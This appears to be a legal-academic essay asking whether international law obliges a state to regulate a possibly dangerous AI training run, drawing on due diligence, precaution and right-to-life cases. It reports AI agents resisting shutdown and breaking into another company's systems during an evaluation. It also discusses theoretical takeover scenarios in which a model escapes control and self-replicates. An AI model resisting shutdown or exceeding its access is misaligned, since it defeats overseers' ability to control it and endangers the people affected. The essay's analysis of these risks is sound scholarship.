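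Even if B wins, it will not get much once the danger has passed. It has suffered no damage, so it cannot claim compensation. Brunnée quotes the court's statement in paragraph 445 that the obligations to stop a wrongful act and not to repeat it apply irrespective of harm. But by then the company has retired the model, and B can ask only for a finding that A acted unlawfully and for assurances about the next model. B's claim could achieve far more during training, when nobody knows whether the warning is a false alarm and the court can still tell A to take it seriously.

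## Whether the duty covers harm caused by AI

International judges have so far tied precaution to the duty to prevent environmental harm. State B fears that an AI model might escape its developer's control and disable hospitals and power stations, or kill people directly, without first damaging any ecosystem. If the duty to prevent does not cover such harm, State A can accept everything the International Court of Justice held in 2025 about plausible warnings and still have no obligation to B.

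Some AI disasters would count as environmental harm. If a model tampered with the controls of a chemical plant and poisoned a river that flows into B, B could bring an ordinary pollution complaint, and the software's role would hardly matter. But harm to people is not always harm to the environment. A blackout, for example, may kill patients on ventilators without damaging the environment. B might quote the court's 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, which described the environment as "the living space, the quality of life and the very health of human beings", but the court was explaining why the environment matters, which does not imply that every injury to people is environmental harm.

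For harm of that kind, B needs a duty that protects people and property as such. Possible sources are the International Law Commission's work on hazardous activities, an older rule about what states may allow on their territory, and human rights law.

### Physical consequences and software

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) seem at first to cover harm caused by AI, because they define harm as harm "caused to persons, property or the environment". The state where the activity takes place and the state where the harm occurs need not share a border. The Commission also declined to list the activities covered, partly because technology changes so quickly that any list would soon be out of date.

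Article 1 is the obstacle to covering harm caused by AI, because it limits the articles to activities that risk significant harm abroad "through their physical consequences". The commentary explains this phrase in two paragraphs, which support different answers on whether such harm is covered.

According to paragraph 16, the Commission used the phrase to keep the project manageable by leaving out harm from monetary, socio-economic and similar policies. If State A's central bank raises interest rates and State B's economy suffers, State B cannot complain under these articles. Given that purpose, an AI model that opens the gates of a dam is much more like a dangerous factory than a change in interest rates.

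Paragraph 17 is stricter. It requires the activity itself to "have a physical quality" and the harm to flow from that quality. Training a model has physical qualities, since it takes a building full of chips that use a lot of power and give off heat. But B fears the danger from what the model can do with information, and A can argue that this is not a physical quality.

The example in the same paragraph helps B more than the rule does. The Commission considered a state that stockpiles weapons. The articles do not cover the danger that someone will use the weapons in a war, because stockpiling does not entail that use. They do cover the risk that the explosive materials in the stockpile will blow up by accident. On this reasoning, a terrorist's use of A's model resembles the use of the weapons in war, because it depends on somebody's later decision. A model that escapes its operators' control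 resembles the accidental explosion. The 2001 articles therefore fit loss of control better than misuse.

The analogy is imperfect because explosiveness is a property of matter, while a model's capabilities are physical only in the thin sense that the model is stored on chips. A tribunal could reasonably decide either way. It would probably be more willing to include a model whose escape could kill people or wreck machinery than one that could only crash a stock market or leak secrets, since those last two harms are not physical either.

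If the articles do not cover software, B could still argue that the customary duty does, but it would have to prove this without relying on a detailed text. Article 1 sets the limits of a single project, and the Commission chose those limits for convenience, so they are poor evidence that customary law has the same limits. States have also not turned the articles into a treaty.

### Solar geoengineering and the development stage

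A may also object that its company is still developing the model and has harmed nobody. Lawyers have debated a similar point about solar geoengineering, a proposed way to cool the planet by reflecting some sunlight, for instance with fine particles sprayed into the upper atmosphere. On a large scale, this might change rainfall in countries that never agreed to it. In 2015 Kerryn Brent, Jeffrey McGee and Amy Maguire examined whether the rule against harming other states has a role in preventing such damage. Nobody has yet tried geoengineering at that scale, so the practical question is what the rule requires while researchers are still developing the technology.

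Early geoengineering research, such as computer simulation, is mostly harmless in itself. In 2010 the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity invoked the precautionary approach and asked governments to prevent geoengineering that may affect biodiversity until there was an adequate scientific basis for it. The request was not binding, and it exempted small-scale research in a controlled setting.

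In 2021 a Harvard team planned to test a balloon and its equipment over northern Sweden, in a flight that would have released no particles. The team dropped the plan after the Saami Council and environmental groups objected, largely because they opposed developing the technology at all. Their objection was politically serious, but it is hard to frame as a complaint under the duty to prevent because the flight threatened nobody. Large-scale use would have required a separate decision, and other states could have invoked the duty then.

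A can say the same about a training run if the model will be dangerous only once somebody releases or misuses it. The comparison fails if the model could escape during training or testing, because then development is the hazardous activity. Other states would also have less time to react to an escaped model than to spraying. Aircraft would have to keep spraying for years to maintain the cooling, whereas Druzin and colleagues describe a system that copies itself across the internet until no central switch can shut it down.

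A could also use the precautionary principle to argue against B. Jesse Reynolds and Floor Fleurke argued in 2013 that precaution can favour climate engineering research, because climate change is itself a grave and uncertain threat that the research might reduce. A's company could similarly say that its model may help to prevent the next pandemic. But Reynolds and Fleurke were writing about field experiments that they expected to carry small risks, whereas A and B disagree about how large the risk from training the model is.

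### The Corfu Channel duty

The broadest statement of what a state owes its neighbours comes from the Corfu Channel case, which the International Court of Justice decided in 1949. In October 1946, two British destroyers had struck mines in the channel's Albanian waters, and more than forty sailors died. The court held Albania responsible, without finding that it had laid the mines, because nobody could have laid them without Albania's knowledge and Albania had not warned the ships. In a passage that the International Law Commission quotes in its 2001 commentary, the court held that a state must not "knowingly" let anyone use its territory for acts "contrary to the rights" of other states.

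This rule mentions neither the environment nor physical consequences, and it belongs to an older tradition. In her outline for the Commission, *La diligence due en droit international*, Ridings (2024) traces due diligence to nineteenth-century disputes about neutrality and the protection of foreigners, long before there was much environmental law.

One of those disputes is close to B's. During the American Civil War, a private British shipyard built the *Alabama*, which the Confederacy used to raid Union merchant ships. The United States complained that Britain should have stopped it. Britain argued that due diligence meant the care governments ordinarily take in their domestic affairs. The arbitrators leaned towards a more demanding American definition, and criticised Britain for overlooking a neutral state's obligation to amend its laws when they are insufficient. On that reasoning, A could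 not excuse itself by saying that its statutes give no regulator power over AI companies. The precedent is limited because the two governments had agreed by treaty on the rules the arbitrators would apply, and American diplomats had told Britain what the ship was for.

The word "knowingly" is a greater difficulty for B. The mines were already in the water, and the court inferred that Albania knew about them, whereas B complains that A ignored a danger that may not exist. In *Statement by Mario Oyarzábal on the First Report on Due Diligence*, Oyarzábal (2026) told his fellow members of the Commission that diligence has never depended on actual notice alone. He said it also includes the vigilance a good government shows in identifying potential risks, and that a state with more technical capability should know more. This would stop A from pleading ignorance if its own experts could have discovered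 the danger. It doesn't quite amount to precaution, because "ought to have known" still suggests that the danger existed.

B would also have to show that the model's behaviour was an act "contrary to the rights" of B. A could object that someone laid the mines in the Corfu Channel on purpose, whereas an escaped model is neither a state nor a person. B's best reply is that A's government would plainly have violated B's rights if it had shut down B's power grid itself, and that the damage is no less when a program A failed to supervise does so.

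### Whether general diligence brings precaution with it

Even if B establishes a broad duty to keep harmful activities from injuring other states, it must still show that this duty includes precaution. Oyarzábal suggests a framework that would make this difficult. He treats the rule against harm as the broad foundation and prevention as its elaboration in environmental law, with its own threshold of significant harm and its own requirement of impact assessments. The courts have attached precaution to the environmental part of this framework, so A could accept the broad rule against harm but deny that it includes precaution.

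He also cautions the Commission against treating environmental practice as a template for all of international law, because some of its features may be distorted when applied to other fields. The International Law Association, a private body, had already abandoned a study of due diligence because it had no workable method for comparing different fields. However, Oyarzábal reports that several states argued in the climate proceedings that due diligence extends beyond environmental harm.

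B can answer with the reasoning of the 2011 seabed opinion, under which a state that waits for proof despite a credible warning is not making its best efforts. This reasoning applies whether the damage would be to a coral reef or a hospital. The argument is sound, but no international court has yet applied it to non-environmental harm.

The Commission may eventually settle the point. In a lecture in February 2026, Ridings, who leads its work on due diligence, asked whether the climate opinion had made possible a general customary duty not to harm the rights and interests of other states, or had left due diligence as a standard that applies only in connection with some other duty. The General Assembly's legal committee is due to begin discussing her first report on 26 October 2026.

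### The dispute over digital diligence

Governments have argued for more than a decade about whether the *Corfu Channel* duty applies to computer networks, mostly with hackers in mind. In 2015 a UN group of experts from twenty governments agreed, as a voluntary norm, that states should not knowingly let others use their territory for internationally wrongful acts carried out with information technology.

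France, Germany, the Netherlands and several other countries have since said that due diligence is a legal obligation online as well. The United Kingdom replied in 2021 that states' description of the norm as non-binding indicates there is not yet enough practice to make it a customary rule for cyberspace. The United States said the same year that it had not found the practice and *opinio juris* to support a general obligation of due diligence. EU Cyber Direct's report *Due Diligence* describes differences between European and Chinese views. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace*, a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, says that these divergences persist and that the Commission's first report concedes the legal character of due diligence is unclear.

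The underlying disagreement is about method. Supporters of a binding duty say that *Corfu Channel* states a general rule, which applies to new technology unless states agree on an exception. Opponents say that due diligence exists only where a particular rule requires it, so a duty in the digital field needs its own proof of state practice and *opinio juris*. The supporters have the stronger argument in principle, because nobody thinks customary rules lapse when a new technology appears. But custom depends on acceptance by states, and the two governments that most clearly rejected the precautionary principle in the climate proceedings have also rejected this duty.

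Even if the supporters prevail, B might not benefit much, because many of them see the duty as one to stop a harmful operation that the government knows about. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* (2017), an influential study of how international law applies to cyber operations, accepts due diligence online but rejects a general duty to take preventive measures. Some governments do accept a preventive element where they know of an identifiable risk, but they have in mind people who intend to cause harm, and a loss of control can happen without anyone intending harm.

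AI development is easier to supervise than hacking, which is a good reason to treat it differently. A duty to prevent all hacking would require a government to watch an enormous volume of traffic, which it could not do well and which would threaten privacy. The largest AI training runs take place in a small number of data centres belonging to companies the government already knows, so State A could supervise them without monitoring anyone's email. A major objection to a duty to prevent online harm therefore does not apply to these training runs, but State B would still be asking a court to extend a duty whose existence is disputed.

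### The argument from the right to life

Druzin and colleagues make the fullest published case for an existing duty to regulate AI, and they avoid that dispute by relying on human rights law. Writing before the climate opinion of July 2025, they start from the claim that precaution is a general principle of international law. They argue that the principle applies beyond the environment, that the risk of human extinction from AI meets its conditions, and that the right to life turns precaution into a positive duty to regulate. They choose human rights law partly because courts and committees already exist to hear human rights complaints, whereas another tribunal with jurisdiction might be hard to find.

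Their claim that precaution is a general principle goes further than their evidence. After reviewing the treaties, they say that precaution is generally considered one of the general principles of international *environmental* law, but their conclusion drops the word "environmental". Several of the authorities they cite, including the 2011 remark about a trend and the textbook by Philippe Sands and his co-authors, also concern custom, which has a different test. They fairly cite the *EC–Biotech* panel on the other side.

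They mention that many national legal systems adopted precaution first, giving the United States and the European Union as examples. A proper argument for a general principle could start this way, but it would need a much wider survey of national law, and the United States denies that precaution is such a principle.

The argument could be made without assuming that precaution is a general principle. If careful conduct includes attention to uncertain warnings, a state that must protect life with due diligence has to heed them either way. The climate opinion supports this version of the argument, since the court accepted precaution as part of due diligence under custom, though only for environmental harm.

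### Precaution beyond the environment

To support extending precaution beyond the environment, Druzin and colleagues point to treaties on chemicals and biotechnology and to the WTO's food-safety agreement, all of which protect human health. They quote Sands and Jacqueline Peel, who see a role for precaution outside environmental law. They also cite *Artegodan*, a case about medicines in which a European Union court held that precaution covers public health and consumer safety and requires authorities to act. Closer to AI, a 2017 European Parliament resolution on robotics called for safety evaluations in line with the precautionary principle before such technologies reach the market.

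This shows that governments use precaution outside environmental protection, but it is weaker evidence of a duty that binds every state. The food-safety agreement permits restrictions but does not require them, *Artegodan* is a decision on European Union law, and the robotics resolution was a request from a regional parliament. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge Trouwborst's contrary view that precaution applies only to the environment.

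They also argue from the purpose of environmental law. The Rio Declaration places human beings "at the centre of concerns for sustainable development", and the 1972 Stockholm Declaration connects the human environment with the enjoyment of the right to life. If states protect nature largely for the sake of people, it seems odd to protect people only from dangers that involve the natural environment. That is a strong reason to extend the rule. But legislators often have broad reasons for passing a narrow rule, and if judges extended every rule as far as its purpose, states would have very little left to negotiate.

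### Extinction risk as a trigger

Druzin and colleagues sort risks into those that scientists agree exist, those that scientists accept as possible without knowing the likelihood, and those whose existence scientists dispute. They put human extinction from AI in the last group and say that precaution still applies to it. To explain why states should not wait for proof, they quote the warning "The proof, we fear, will kill us," which Vanuatu's ambassador gave climate negotiators in 1991, when the science was less settled.

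Human extinction would be serious and irreversible damage. The evidence for the threat is more open to attack, because at this step they rely mainly on the alarm of many leading experts. That alarm shows that informed people believe there is a danger, but a court would want to know why. Elsewhere in the article they describe a mechanism, drawn largely from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. A system with almost any goal has reasons to avoid being switched off and to acquire resources, since both help it reach the goal. B would do better to lead with that mechanism and any evidence it has about A's own model, and use the experts' alarm as support.

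According to Druzin and colleagues, critics such as the legal scholar John McGinnis argue that the benefits of AI are certain and the risk of extinction is speculative, so regulators should wait until they know more. Druzin and colleagues answer that the legal test is cost-effectiveness, not a balance of costs and benefits. They add that Cass Sunstein, whose criticism of precaution McGinnis relies on, makes an exception for potential catastrophes to which nobody can assign a probability. Sunstein calls this the Anti-Catastrophe Principle.

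The reply answers critics who claim that Sunstein supports them. It doesn't establish a legal duty, because Sunstein was proposing a policy for regulators, and even he wants them to choose the least costly means. B also doesn't need the same article's more ambitious suggestion that developers should have to prove their products safe.

### From the right to life to a duty to regulate

Human rights treaties bind states but place no direct obligations on companies, so the ban on arbitrary killing applies to AI that a government builds or uses, but not to A's private company. Druzin and colleagues rely instead on the positive side of the right to life, which requires a state to protect people from threats that others create.

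This part of their argument has solid support. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Budayeva v Russia* (2008), a case about deadly mudslides, that the duty can arise even when no human caused the danger. So A could not escape the duty by saying that the model acted without instructions. The court expects states to regulate the "licensing, setting up, operation, security and supervision" of dangerous activities, but gives them some freedom to choose the means.

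The harder question is how certain the danger must be for the duty to apply. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), a case about police protection of a threatened family, the European Court of Human Rights required a "real and immediate risk" to identified people. An uncertain danger to all of humanity would be unlikely to meet that test. Druzin and colleagues argue that a broader standard applies to large-scale hazards. They cite *Öneryıldız v Turkey* (2004), in which methane exploded at a rubbish tip in Istanbul and killed 39 people living nearby.

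*Öneryıldız* resembles B's complaint in one respect, because experts had warned the authorities about methane two years earlier and they did not act. But methane explosions were well understood. The case is about ignoring a known danger, so it supports prevention more than precaution.

B can find more helpful wording in General Comment No. 36 of the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors compliance with the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. The Committee says that states must respond to "reasonably foreseeable threats" to life and that a state can breach this duty even if nobody dies. It also endorses the precautionary approach, but in a paragraph about the environment. General comments are not binding, but courts take them seriously.

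The Committee has been more cautious when deciding cases. Druzin and colleagues cite *Daniel Billy v Australia* (2022), in which it considered a threat to life from rising seas ten to fifteen years ahead, but they do not dwell on the outcome. The Committee found that Australia had violated the islanders' rights to their homes, private life and culture, but not their right to life, partly because there was still time to protect or relocate them. A could use that reasoning against B, unless B showed that an escaped model would leave no time to protect people.

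### What the rights courts have said about precaution

*Tătar v Romania* (2009) is the European court's clearest use of the precautionary principle. In January 2000 a dam gave way at a gold-processing plant in Baia Mare, and cyanide-contaminated water poured into nearby rivers. A father and son who lived close to the plant complained that the pollution had worsened the son's asthma, but they could not prove it. The court still found a violation because Romania had failed to assess the plant's risks properly and to inform nearby residents, and it cited the precautionary principle in support.

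B can cite *Tătar* to argue that failing to examine a risk may be a breach even when the victim cannot prove the injury. The case is otherwise less useful to B because the court decided it under the right to private and family life, the danger was industrial pollution, and an accident had already shown that the danger was real.

The Inter-American Court of Human Rights came closer to supporting B in its 2017 advisory opinion OC-23/17. It held that states must act in keeping with the precautionary principle to protect the right to life where there may be serious and irreversible damage to the environment, even without scientific certainty. This ties a duty to protect life to uncertain risk, but only where the threat comes through the environment. The court's 2025 opinion on the climate emergency, which called for "enhanced due diligence", has the same limitation.

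Druzin and colleagues bridge the gap with the principle that courts should interpret rights so as to make them effective in practice. They quote Yuval Shany, who led the drafting of General Comment No. 36 and compared late intervention to closing the stable door after the horse has bolted. Their argument is persuasive because the right to life protects people from death whatever its cause, so it gives a court less reason than environmental law does to treat harm from software differently from harm from cyanide. The same right could also support A to some extent, since UNESCO has encouraged states to use AI to improve health and protect life.

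A court that accepted the argument would probably accept it narrowly. It could hold that A must regulate an activity if credible evidence suggests the activity may kill large numbers of people, without deciding whether precaution is a general principle.

### People in other countries

States generally owe human rights duties only to people within their jurisdiction, which usually means people on their territory or people abroad over whom they exercise some form of control. B's population lives outside A, and a company's model running in A's data centre does not give A control over them in the usual sense.

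Druzin and colleagues again rely on OC-23/17, in which the Inter-American Court held that people abroad can come within a state's jurisdiction if an activity on its territory harms them and the state has effective control over that activity. Druzin and colleagues conclude that this clearly applies to any threat to life that starts in one state and reaches another. General Comment No. 36 also covers people abroad if a state's activities affect their right to life in a direct and reasonably foreseeable way.

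The European Court of Human Rights has rejected that approach. In *Duarte Agostinho* (2024), six young people in Portugal complained about the greenhouse gas emissions of Portugal and 32 other countries. The judges held that the other countries did not have jurisdiction over the applicants merely because emissions on their territory contributed to harm in Portugal. They feared that a looser test would make states answerable to people almost anywhere in the world. The same reasoning would apply to harm from an AI company's product that could affect everyone.

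The duty is even harder to apply to the countries with the leading AI developers. The United States is a party to the International Covenant but maintains that it owes no duties under it to people outside American territory. China signed the Covenant in 1998 but has never ratified it. Neither country is a party to the American or European convention. Druzin and colleagues argue that the right to life is also customary law. This is widely accepted, but it does not establish how far the positive duty extends abroad.

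The importance of these limits on jurisdiction depends on the disaster. If an escaped model could disable B's hospitals but leave A unharmed, the limits might defeat B's claim under human rights law. If the model could kill everyone, it would also endanger A's own residents, who are undoubtedly within A's jurisdiction. The precautions A owes them would also protect B, and A's own citizens might have the strongest complaint.

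## When uncertain AI risk triggers the duty

Even if a court accepts that State A's duty to prevent harm extends to AI, State B must still point to some evidence of danger before A has to act. International tribunals have differed widely on how much evidence is needed. The Trail Smelter arbitrators required convincing evidence of an injury in 1941, while the Seabed Disputes Chamber accepted plausible indications of a potential risk in 2011.

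These thresholds concern what the evidence must show. They don't determine which of the two states must prove it, or how firmly. For example, B might have to prove beyond serious doubt that A received a warning, even though the warning itself was inconclusive.

### From proven injury to plausible indications

The strictest threshold comes from *Trail Smelter*. Fumes from a smelter in British Columbia drifted into Washington State, and the arbitrators ordered the smelter to stop causing damage there. But they limited the rule against cross-border harm to cases "of serious consequence" with "clear and convincing evidence" of the injury. This suited a dispute about damage that had already begun. For AI, it would mean that an affected state could complain only after a model had escaped and hurt somebody, which would be too late if the harm were irreversible.

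In its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice quoted this passage as the first recognition of the duty to prevent, but it did not adopt the arbitrators' threshold. It held in paragraph 274 that the duty can apply before anyone has suffered harm, if there is a risk of significant future harm. So A can cite *Trail Smelter* for the history of the duty, but not for what B must show today.

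The next threshold comes from the International Court of Justice's *Case Concerning the Gabcikovo-Nagymaros Project* (1997). Hungary and Czechoslovakia had agreed by treaty in 1977 to build a system of dams and locks on the Danube. Hungary stopped work in 1989, saying it feared for its drinking water and wildlife. It later pleaded necessity, which excuses a state for breaking an obligation if that was the only way to protect an essential interest from a "grave and imminent peril". The court accepted that the environment was an essential interest of Hungary's but rejected the plea.

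The judges held that even serious uncertainty about the ecological effects could not by itself establish a peril, and that "mere apprehension" of a possible one was not enough. A distant danger could count as imminent only if it was already certain and inevitable. A committee of the Hungarian Academy of Sciences had reported in June 1989 that the effects could not yet be evaluated, and that a reliable forecast would need at least five years of monitoring after construction. The judges cited this report as evidence that nobody had established a peril, whereas a supporter of precaution would have cited it as a reason to be careful. Hungary also had other ways to respond, such as treating the river water before supplying it to Budapest, even if they cost more.

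An uncertain risk of losing control of an AI model would also fail this test. But the court was deciding whether Hungary could break a treaty, and it makes sense to demand more of a state seeking to be excused from its own promise than of one asking a neighbour to take care. The judgment would apply directly to B only if B broke one of its own obligations in order to stop the training and then pleaded necessity.

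The two lower thresholds, "reliable scientific evidence" and "plausible indications", come from the climate opinion. The court defined neither phrase. Reliable scientific evidence presumably means findings that other specialists can check, such as the results of repeated experiments. The evidence can be reliable even when the risk is small. Engineers, for example, know a good deal about how rarely nuclear reactors melt down.

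The seabed judges at ITLOS explained "plausible indications" slightly more fully. They applied the phrase where scientific evidence about an activity's "scope and potential negative impact" is insufficient. An indication can therefore fall well short of a measured risk, but it must point to a danger from that activity. The judges also quoted Article 206 of the Law of the Sea Convention, which requires states to assess planned activities once they have "reasonable grounds for believing" that the activities may cause substantial pollution. This sounds a little stricter than plausible indications, though it may be hard to think of a case that would pass one test and fail the other.

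### Small chances of very large harm

Even good evidence may show only a remote danger, so a court must also decide how likely the harm has to be. In paragraph 275 of its climate opinion, the International Court of Justice adopted a sliding scale, partly borrowed from the 2024 opinion of the law of the sea tribunal. Whether an activity poses a risk of significant harm depends on the "probability or foreseeability" of the harm and its severity, assessed together. The more probable and serious the possible harm, the more care the state must take.

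The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on hazardous activities define risk to include a high probability of significant harm at one end of a scale and a low probability of disastrous harm at the other. A pipeline that leaks into a shared river every few years would fall under the first, and a nuclear power station near a border under the second. A paint warehouse that might have a moderate spill once in a thousand years would not qualify, because the Commission excluded a very low probability of harm that is significant but not disastrous. In 2025 the Institute of International Law adopted the same definition for environmental harm beyond national jurisdiction and added that it includes long-term impacts.

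B's complaint concerns a possible catastrophe, and the definition covers even unlikely catastrophes, so A cannot dismiss the complaint as improbable. But the definition is hard to apply here because nobody knows how unlikely the catastrophe is. The Commission took the idea of combining probability and magnitude from a 1990 code on accidental pollution of rivers and lakes, where past accidents provide some basis for an estimate.

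A can therefore argue that the definition allows for low probability but not for weak evidence. An estimate that a reactor has a small chance of meltdown may rest on decades of data, whereas the chance that A's model escapes control could be one in ten or zero. B can first answer that the court wrote of probability *or foreseeability*, so a danger may count if an informed person can foresee it, even if they cannot estimate its probability.

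B's second answer is that a government has to decide what to do even when it is uncertain. Suppose A's officials think there is a 5 per cent chance that the pessimists are right and the danger is one in ten, and a 95 per cent chance that there is no danger. Their overall estimate is then one in 200, which is high for a disaster. This reasoning is standard in decision theory, but the climate opinion does not adopt it, and judges may distrust a figure based largely on guesses. The phrase "plausible indications" allows them to take the danger seriously without a numerical estimate.

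### Why a bare possibility is not enough

If severity can make up for improbability, any imaginable disaster might seem to trigger the duty. If risk is simply probability multiplied by severity, no probability is too low to count when the harm is large enough. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing all eight billion people on Earth comes to eight expected deaths, and far more if one counts the future generations who would never be born. By this calculation, governments would owe neighbouring states precautions against almost any experiment that someone could link to human extinction.

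The International Law Commission wanted to avoid imposing duties "in respect of virtually any activity", and its commentary limits those duties by treating risk as an objective matter that depends on what "a properly informed observer" appreciated or should have appreciated. If no such observer could have been aware of a danger at the time, later harm does not prove that the activity was risky. An activity can also be risky even if the people in charge of it believe it is safe.

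This limit excludes fears that informed people have investigated and found baseless, and probably those that nobody can explain. An observer cannot foresee a harm without some idea of how it would come about, so B has to explain how A's model could cause it, as it would to overcome the WTO judges' objection to "theoretical uncertainty". The standard also protects B if its alarm proves false, because under the commentary foreseeability depends on what an informed observer could have known when the activity took place, not on what later research revealed.

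One practical reason to ignore bare possibilities is that they can support opposite actions. We can imagine that A's model will end civilisation, or that it will prevent a pandemic that would have done so. If both possibilities counted, A would have a duty to stop the training and an equally good reason to speed it up. A has to look at the evidence to choose between them.

A low threshold is also easier to accept if, as the climate opinion suggests, a warning backed by little evidence at first requires only an inquiry. The Commission's commentary supports this, since it requires State A to keep finding out which activities carry such a risk as well as to control those it already knows to be dangerous. State A would have much better grounds to object if the same warning required it to shut the company down.

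### Theory on its own

Bostrom argues that a system with almost any goal would have reasons to resist shutdown and seek resources. This describes how the harm could come about, so it offers more than a bare possibility. It is less clear whether the argument counts as a plausible *indication*, because that word suggests that somebody has observed something.

Some theoretical warnings about global dangers have proved right and others wrong. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that gases used in spray cans would destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The United States banned most sprays containing them in 1978, seven years before scientists reported the ozone hole over Antarctica. In 2008 some people feared that the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, would create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. Physicists investigated and pointed out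 that cosmic rays had been causing more energetic collisions for billions of years.

Both warnings justified an inquiry, which supported one and ruled out the other. The theory about AI is harder to check. Molina and Rowland could use laboratory measurements of chemical reactions, and the physicists had evidence from nature. Researchers can test today's models, but not more capable ones that nobody has built yet.

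The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are sceptical about the risk of catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by pursuing aims its makers did not intend. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they call this risk speculative, meaning that nobody knows whether the true risk is zero. They also expect that a system would have to prove reliable in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones.

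The precautionary principle still applies to AI despite their first point, because it exists partly for dangers that may turn out not to be real. But the point does support a modest response, such as more research, while the only evidence of the danger is theoretical. Their second point is a prediction about how careful companies and their customers will be, and B complains that A has done nothing to make them careful.

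A court would probably find theory insufficient for the three stricter thresholds. It might accept a well-explained theory as a plausible indication, particularly if qualified researchers hold it and A has never examined it. But B would be taking a considerable risk by relying on theory alone.

### Test results and real incidents

By late 2026, the evidence of AI risk was no longer only theoretical. In July, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts appointed through the UN, published its *Preliminary Report*. According to dpa-AFX's *UN Experts' First Global AI Study Warns Of Technology's 'too High' Risks*, the panel warned that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, will obey instructions, and that evidence of violations is accumulating. The Kurdish news outlet Rudaw reports that the panel also found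 that some AI systems had resisted human attempts to shut them down.

In August, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported that OpenAI's agents had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an evaluation in July.

This is evidence of unauthorised conduct, but it is far from being evidence that AI will cause human extinction. To connect the two, B would have to show that a model could keep acting against its operators' wishes after they noticed, escape the control of anyone able to switch it off, and then do enormous damage. A break-in demonstrates some of the necessary skill, but not that people would be unable to regain control. Resistance to shutdown is closer to what the theory predicts, but a model that resists in an artificial test may not resist in ordinary use, or may not succeed.

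B may not need to close that gap, because the duty to prevent does not require a risk of extinction. It requires a risk of "significant" harm, which the International Law Commission's commentary describes as more than detectable but not necessarily serious or substantial. An agent that disabled a hospital's computers in B for several days could cause significant harm. If the duty covers harm done through software, documented break-ins may already be reliable scientific evidence of such a risk.

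B could therefore rely on the smaller harm to trigger the duty, then cite the possible catastrophe to argue that A must take particular care. A will answer that evidence of break-ins justifies better computer security, not a halt to training. That reply is fair if the evidence for the larger danger is weak, because B cannot use proof of one risk to demand measures suited to another.

Developers' reports contain evidence for both states. Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on its model Claude Opus 4.6 concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that the model's own misaligned actions would contribute substantially to a catastrophe. This rating deserves some weight because a developer can study its model and training records in ways outsiders cannot. But Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the result, and the rating covers only this model and its safeguards.

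Such a rating might even help B legally. "Very low but not negligible" is roughly how an engineer might describe the danger of a nuclear accident, and the 2001 definition of risk was meant to include activities of that sort. The rating would still help A argue about what A had to do, because A could use it to show that somebody had looked for the danger and found it small.

Evidence can also go out of date. The Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous, and added that new scientific knowledge may reveal a weakness in a structure thought to be sound. The Commission's articles may then begin to apply to an activity they did not cover when it started. If A had cleared a type of model before the incidents of 2026, it would have to check whether its reasons still held.

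### What scientists agree on

Broad scientific agreement that A's model could cause a catastrophe would be B's best evidence, but no such agreement exists. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, produced by more than a hundred experts under the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and published in February, concluded that current systems lacked the capabilities for a catastrophic loss of control but were improving in relevant areas. It also concluded that experts disagreed about how likely such an event was. The report came out before the summer's incidents and several of the year's more capable models, so A could not rely on it alone for a model trained in October.

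In The National's *UN warns AI is advancing faster than science and regulation* (2026), Maria Ressa, co-chair of the UN panel, explains that the panel included only findings backed by a broad scientific consensus. Some of that consensus is about what scientists do not know. Bengio, the other co-chair, warned that science "currently cannot guarantee" that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase.

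The lack of a guarantee is not evidence of danger, and A could reply that scientists cannot give such a guarantee for most technologies. B would do better to cite the panel's findings that agents have violated instructions and that people lack reliable ways to control highly autonomous systems. The second finding suggests that developers may be unable to contain the kind of misbehaviour they have already seen.

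The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI also observed that clear evidence may arrive only after the chance to act on it has passed. This is a good argument for a low threshold, but it does not help show that AI meets that threshold, because someone could make the same argument about a danger that does not exist.

The panel's report might be most useful to B as proof that A had notice. The Commission's commentary requires that a state knew, or should have known, that an activity carried a risk of significant harm. According to The National, the report went to all 193 UN member states, and Ressa said that the world "can no longer say we did not know". After July 2026, A could dispute the panel's findings, but it could hardly claim to be unaware of them.

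Some prominent researchers doubt that current methods will produce the kind of system B fears. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, said in an Alliancy article of September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. The Forecasting Research Institute reported in June 2026 that the median expert in its survey expected artificial general intelligence in 2050, if it arrived this century. The survey used a demanding definition, under which AI would have to outperform most professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

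These forecasts are evidence for A, but they have limits. The same institute has said that recent test results suggest its median expert is substantially underestimating progress. A model might also escape its operators without being better than most professionals at everything. Distance in time is a weak defence by itself, because under the climate opinion states must consider the long-term risks of current activities. The forecasts help A more on the narrower question of whether *this* training run is dangerous, since it probably is not if the necessary capabilities are decades away.

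On the evidence of 2026, a court could reasonably find plausible indications that developers may lose control of advanced models. It would have much more difficulty finding reliable scientific evidence of a risk of human extinction, because well-informed researchers still disagree about whether that risk exists. Their disagreement does not defeat a claim based on plausible indications, because that standard covers cases where the science is unsettled.

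### No climate panel for AI

The judges in the climate case had unusually good scientific support. The International Court of Justice regarded reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as the best available science. Foster notes that the judges met past and present IPCC authors before the hearings, and she thinks this likely increased their confidence in the opinion's scientific content. Governments also approve the summaries of IPCC reports line by line, which makes it awkward for them to dispute the contents later.

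No body has that standing on AI. The UN panel has published one preliminary report, and the United Nations (2026) expects its first comprehensive report in 2027. Engadget's *UN report says policymakers are struggling to keep up* describes the panel's role as scientific rather than regulatory, but this does not weaken its standing in court, because the IPCC is not a regulator either. The greater problem is the state of the science. In a passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Why the UN’s first scientific report on AI wants governments to act*, the panel called evaluation methods "underdeveloped" and the institutions for independent risk assessment "embryonic".

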